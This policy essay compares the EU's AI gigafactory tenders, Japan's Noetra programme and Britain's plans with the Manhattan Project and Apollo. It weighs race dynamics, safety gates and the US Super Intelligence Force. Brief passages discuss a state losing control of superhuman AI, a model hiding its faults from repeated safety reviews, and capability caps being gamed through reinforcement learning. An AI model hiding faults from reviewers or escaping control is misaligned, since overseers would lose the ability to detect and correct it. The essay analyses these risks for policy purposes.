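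On 5 November EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, and kept 3 December for the large ones. It explained in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) that some governments needed more time to finish their national budgets and commit money. Companies also had to resubmit their bids through a new link.

If officials take as long to choose as the June slides suggest, they could sign contracts for the medium sites around April 2027. The companies would then have up to 18 months, until about October 2028, to start operating, and up to another year for the expansion. On that schedule, the first phase would open about two and a half years after the Commission had hoped to invite bids.

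Some companies were ready before the governments were. České Radiokomunikace, which wants to host the Czech site, is already building a large data centre near Prague. Jan Kavalírek, who works on its bid, told Sedlák that another unexpected delay did not look very professional. The delay gave other bidders time they needed. Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described the Spanish bid in September as far from meeting the EU's deadlines, although it already included Telefónica, Santander and the Catalan government. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nokia, Telia and three other firms announced a joint bid as late as mid-November.

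The EU seems to have enough private partners, at least on paper, but it is unclear whether they will invest €20 billion. The governments have made that decision harder by leaving most of their own contribution uncertain.

### Japan's trillion yen

Japan has moved faster. In December 2025, *Japan's $6 billion bet on domestic foundational AI* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that the government would provide about 1 trillion yen ($6.3 billion) over five years, starting in fiscal 2026, to a new company that would build the country's largest foundation model. About ten firms, including the technology investor SoftBank, were to found the company. The Daily Star's *Japan plans $19 billion domestic AI project*, citing the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, put the whole project at 3 trillion yen, including 2 trillion that SoftBank planned to spend on data centres.

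The founders set up their company, apparently the one now called Noetra, in April 2026. By July it had 44 corporate investors, with Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda at its centre. The industry ministry's programme, the FRONTia Project, still has a total of 1 trillion yen, according to IDC's *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (2026).

The ministry is spending 387.3 billion yen of this in the first year, which leaves an average of about 153 billion for each of the other four. Early spending makes sense because a fixed sum quickly falls behind what the leading companies spend. But it also weakens any later gate, since about 60 percent of the money will be gone by the middle of the programme if the ministry spreads the rest evenly.

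The money passes through NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial research and usually evaluates long projects partway through. The total is much clearer than what Noetra must show to receive the later payments. Noetra could meet the target of "Japan's largest model" while falling further behind the frontier, because the target is relative only to other Japanese models.

Noetra's backers want its model to control robots and machinery, and Japanese manufacturers have a lot of experience and data to offer. The Decoder describes large Japanese companies that rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba, but worry about sending sensitive factory data to servers abroad. Noetra is to process all its data in Japan, partly in a former Sharp screen factory near Osaka.

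Japan's rivals in AI are mainly suppliers it would like to depend on less. Asia Times describes Japan as intending to be a serious contender in what most people see as a contest between the United States and China. The 1 trillion yen is much more likely to be enough for the more modest aim of keeping factory data in Japan.

There is no clear sign that Noetra's designers drew on the Fifth Generation project. The new programme avoids two of that project's weaknesses, since the companies now have their own money at stake and the engineers are using Nvidia's chips instead of inventing a special computer. Both choices are common in AI today, so the designers could have made them without drawing on the 1980s project. Noetra plans to hire about 100 engineers, roughly as many as Ishikawa counted in the earlier project.

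### Elections, budgets and foreign suppliers

Of the three, only Britain changed course after an election. But the new government cancelled £1.3 billion that had not been budgeted and, in the same week, kept £300 million that it had already distributed. The election gave ministers an opportunity to cancel, and the lack of funding made it easy. Although John Healey had replaced Reeves as chancellor by August 2026, the work at Edinburgh continued.

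In the EU, many governments have to agree on their budgets, which has caused delays even though no one decided to cancel. Like the gigafactories, the EU's earlier research programme, ESPRIT, relied on partners paying half. But ESPRIT gave grants for research, whereas a gigafactory needs billions for construction before it can earn anything.

None of the three sponsors has blamed obsolete technology for a change of plan. Obsolescence has been more of a consequence of delay, and planners can limit it by choosing their chips late, as EPCC and EuroHPC both intend to do.

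Fear of dependence has given all three a reason to continue. In July 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reported that European leaders worried foreign states could "weaponize" technology that Europeans rely on. According to a Commission report, the EU's five largest cloud providers were all American. This fear helped enlarge the gigafactory plan from five sites to seven, but it did not persuade governments to provide the €20 billion first mentioned. In Japan, the same fear has supported a large programme from the start. The number of companies involved has quadrupled, while the government's share has stayed the same.

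The European plan is easier to defend as insurance against losing access to American cloud services than as an attempt to match the leading companies. As an attempt to match them, it looks close to pointless, because its entire €30 billion, public and private, is less than Amazon expects to invest in two months of 2026.

That insurance has a serious gap, because the chips in the gigafactories and in Noetra's platform will mostly be American. According to EuroHPC's slides, operators must be immune to foreign laws that reach into Europe, but any that buy American processors must also comply with whatever restrictions the United States places on the processors' use.

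## Would a government programme for superhuman AI have a fixed budget and milestones?

A government racing its rivals to build superhuman AI would probably set milestones but no fixed budget. Supporters of such a programme usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to Apollo, which put people on the Moon. The American government did not fix the cost of either in advance.

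People who write about such a programme describe its goal as either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that is at least as good as the most capable people at every kind of mental work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) defines superintelligence, the more ambitious goal, as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all such work.

### The Manhattan Project

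The Manhattan Project was a crash programme, meaning that its leaders put speed above cost and tried several technical routes at once. In 1942 nobody knew the best way to make the material for a bomb, so the project both separated out the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosion and made plutonium in a reactor. For uranium alone, it eventually built plants for three separation methods, which used magnets, porous barriers and heat.

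Suppose three methods each cost 100 and take a year to try, and each has a 40 percent chance of working. Trying all three at once costs 300 and takes a year. Trying them one at a time and stopping at the first success costs an average of 196 and takes an average of almost two years. The chance that at least one works is 78 percent either way, so a sponsor that tries all three at once pays about 50 percent more to finish in about half the time.

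The duplication also had an unplanned benefit. None of the three uranium plants worked well enough alone, so in 1945 engineers passed the uranium through all of them in turn.

The project's leaders held reviews and dropped a fourth method, the centrifuge, in November 1942, but they had no fixed budget. In December 1942 they told President Roosevelt that the work would cost about $400 million, and by the end of 1945 it had cost nearly $2 billion. Most members of Congress did not know what the money was for.

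In March 1945 James Byrnes, who coordinated the war economy, warned Roosevelt that spending on the Manhattan Project was approaching $2 billion with no certainty of a result. He suggested that outside scientists review it, because even eminent scientists might continue a project rather than admit that it had failed. Byrnes was describing a soft budget constraint more than thirty years before Kornai named it. Henry Stimson, the war secretary, reassured Roosevelt, and the project continued without the review. The first test succeeded four months later, but Byrnes's concern had been reasonable.

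### Apollo

Apollo had a fixed goal and deadline. In May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union sent the first person into space, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Congress voted the money year by year. NASA's budget rose from about $1 billion in 1961 to nearly $6 billion in 1966. By 1969, the year of the landing, it had fallen by more than a quarter, because most of the expensive construction was over and the Vietnam War was competing for money. In 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned landings.

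| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Early estimate of the cost | $400 million (1942) | About $20 billion (1961) |
| Final cost | Nearly $2 billion | About $25 billion |
| Time to first success | Just under 3 years | Just over 8 years |
| Fixed budget | No | No |
| Fixed date | No | End of 1969 |
| Public milestones | None | A series of test flights |

Apollo's cost was much closer to its estimate. James Webb, who ran NASA, had added a large margin to his engineers' figures, and the engineers already knew roughly what a Moon rocket had to do. Superhuman AI is more like the bomb in 1942, since nobody knows how much compute it needs or whether current methods are enough. It also lacks a clear final test. Anyone could tell whether a bomb had exploded or an astronaut had come home, but experts could argue for years about whether an AI model was superhuman.

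Today's AI companies already spend more than an Apollo-sized budget would provide, so a government that wanted to lead would have to work through them or take over their computers. The atomic bomb programme did not face this constraint in 1942, because no company was building its own bomb.

### Three proposals for a state project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give these companies' orders the highest priority rating, so suppliers would have to fill them first. The commission gave no total cost or date, and the only milestone was AGI. Congress could stop the programme by refusing further money, but the long contracts would make that harder than it was with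 Apollo.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a partnership between the American government, AI companies and allied democracies in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the companies to join a national effort more or less voluntarily, much as aircraft makers work for the Pentagon, and expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. The most important milestone would be AI that could do the work of AI researchers, because it could then speed up its own development.

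The American president would have the most power to stop this project. Aschenbrenner's model for the role of allies was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. A similar agreement on AI would give allies a say in how the United States used the finished system but no power to halt its development.

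Hastings-Woodhouse's centralised project has the clearest checkpoints of the three, with a safety check before each stage. The American government would run the project and presumably pay for it. But the government would also be under pressure to win, so the checkpoints would be stronger if a separate body had to approve the money for the next stage.

None of these proposals has a fixed budget, because a government that believes its survival depends on winning the race would accept almost any cost. In Roberts and Weitzman's model, a sponsor stops a project when finishing it would cost too much relative to the expected benefit. Such a government would value success so highly that the project would almost always pass an ordinary milestone review.

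### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept two premises that people who favour racing usually hold, without arguing for them. One is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. This would require AI to improve so suddenly that rivals could not keep up, and to overcome nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that discourages nuclear states from attacking each other. The other is that states understand superintelligence would bring this advantage and put their own survival first.

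If both premises are true, a rival that sees the project nearing success has a reason to attack. It would have to act before the project was finished, and it could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the rival might not attack. It might not understand the stakes, but that contradicts the second premise. The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. The rival might expect to win the race, but then the race is close and the United States could lose.

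If a superhuman AI programme threatened to disarm a rival state, publishing its milestones would be risky, because the rival could use them to work out how long it had left to act. Apollo could publish its schedule because a Moon landing posed no such threat. But if the AI programme kept its milestones secret, most of Congress could not judge whether it was on course.

The state might also lose control of its AI. An AI that could defeat another superpower's armed forces could presumably defeat those of the country that built it, and a sudden jump in ability would leave little time for testing. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman think such concentrated power would probably be incompatible with liberal democracy, especially since a race encourages speed and secrecy.

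This argument is strong against anyone who fully accepts both premises. A government could avoid it by assuming that AI will improve gradually and rivals will stay roughly level, but it would then have much less reason to start a crash programme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rapid AI development could destabilise society through a series of smaller disruptions, or lead people to hand over power to AI systems bit by bit. These risks do not depend on a sudden military advantage, so a government that expects gradual progress still has to consider them.

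### What if the rival does not hold back?

Supporters of racing can reply that the United States cannot make China stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Each side gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer 3.

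Katzke and Futerman argue that the situation is a trust dilemma. If racing is as dangerous as its supporters' premises imply, winning alone is worse than both sides holding back. Each side would then race only if it thought the other was likely to.

How likely depends on the values. The first row below uses Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers, which they chose only to show the order of preference. The numbers in the other two rows are invented. All three rows use a value of 3 when both sides hold back and 0 for being left behind.

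| Value of racing alone | Value when both race | Hold back if the chance that the rival races is |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Never low enough |
| 2.5 | 2 | Below 20% |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | Below 50% |

In the last row, a race between the two is so dangerous that a government should hold back even if it thinks there is a 40 percent chance its rival will race. If such a race were worse than being left behind, a government should hold back even if it were certain its rival would race.

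This reasoning assumes that the rival sees the same values, which may not be true. Chinese leaders might think that advanced AI is easy to control, and then racing alone would look attractive to them however dangerous it really is. The American estimate of China's plans could also be badly wrong, as the estimate of Germany's plans was in 1942.

Some supporters of racing also think it could make AI safer. Researchers may need very capable models to learn how to control them, and may need those models' help with the research, so a slowdown could delay safety work too. This is a fair objection to stopping all AI development, but it does not justify a race, because researchers could spend longer studying each model before anyone built the next.

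Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified if the other side is certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible and that each government can influence the other's choice. Deterrence is one way to do this, since a state has less to gain from racing alone if it expects its rivals to punish or disrupt its project. But the threat has to be credible, and carrying it out could start the war that Katzke and Futerman want to avoid.

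The safer way is an agreement that each side can verify. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would play little part in the ordinary economy. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because companies train the most capable models in data centres that also serve paying customers. An inspector would have to find out what the chips were doing as well as where they were. An agreement that covered only government projects would also leave those companies free to continue.

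A government can race and offer to cooperate at the same time. In September 1963 Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon in a speech to the United Nations, while NASA's budget was still growing. The Soviet Union did not take up the offer.

### Gates that test safety

Most gates in earlier programmes tested whether the technology worked well enough to justify more funding, whereas a safety gate tests whether people can control what they have built. At a safety gate, better performance than expected might be a reason to stop, because the safeguards may have been designed for a weaker system.

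In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something similar for AI companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The companies would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

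Such limits need a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads *n* words, and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave in advance to the words that actually came next. Then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a developer can track it throughout training. Companies might agree to pause whenever a model first scored below 4 on a secret set of texts.

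Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures in December and offered to collaborate, but objected to the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at writing software or planning an attack without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep making its model more capable without crossing it.

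Kaplan's objection is convincing if perplexity is the only measure, but perplexity might still be useful as one of several triggers for a closer inspection. Even a perfect measure of ability would only show when to hold a safety review. The reviewers would still have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, and there is no agreed test for that.

### Would safety gates survive a close race?

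Small lapses in review matter because a long programme has many reviews. Suppose a project has five stages, each with a 10 percent chance of producing a dangerous model, and reviewers catch 80 percent of dangerous models. The chance that at least one gets through is about 10 percent. If hurried reviewers catch only half, it rises to about 23 percent. This assumes mistakes at different stages are independent. Repeating the same kind of test at every stage would help much less if a model had learned to hide its faults from it.

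During the Apollo programme, NASA became more careful after a highly visible disaster, but readier to take risks when a rival seemed close. After a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, it flew no crews for about 20 months, although it still believed it was racing the Soviet Union. In 1968, however, it successfully sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first crewed flight of its largest rocket. NASA chose this mission mainly because the lunar lander was late, but the CIA had also reported that a Soviet crew might soon make the same trip.

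An AI project might not get such a warning before its first serious accident. Companies have also abandoned safety commitments under much less pressure than a race between states would create. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI did not keep its promise to give 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligence. The company disbanded the team in 2024.

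In a close race, the project's leaders would therefore probably waive a safety gate if they had the power to. The gate would be more likely to stay in force if an outside body controlled the money or chips for the next stage, because the decision would no longer belong to people whose careers depend on continuing. It would also help if the rival could verify that the project had paused, since that would give the rival a reason to pause too.

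### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force for coordinating federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its aim is to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests. Clayton leads it with senior officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff. As Fortune describes it, the announcement includes no budget and no instruction to build a model.

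The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the force asked the president's science advisers to study the risks. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of AI models. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

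The force has also taken on two practical tasks. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches and other incidents. Clayton and the national cyber director will oversee a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls.

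This accord now has dated milestones. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company can meet all these dates without showing that any of its models is safe, and can keep training a larger one in the meantime.

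Members of the administration disagree about how much to oversee AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that the treasury secretary and Trump's chief of staff have encouraged some oversight, while Michael, who is building the warning system, is wary of anything that might slow the companies down. Scott Kupor, another of the force's leaders, told Curi that fixed rules could quickly become outdated and that "we need to win". He thought audits and direct reports to company boards would be effective, because directors who ignored them could face trouble under securities law.

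If the 120 days run from the October meeting, they end on 12 February 2027. Kupor said the force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, but that it was too early to know. He did not suggest that the government build its own superintelligence.
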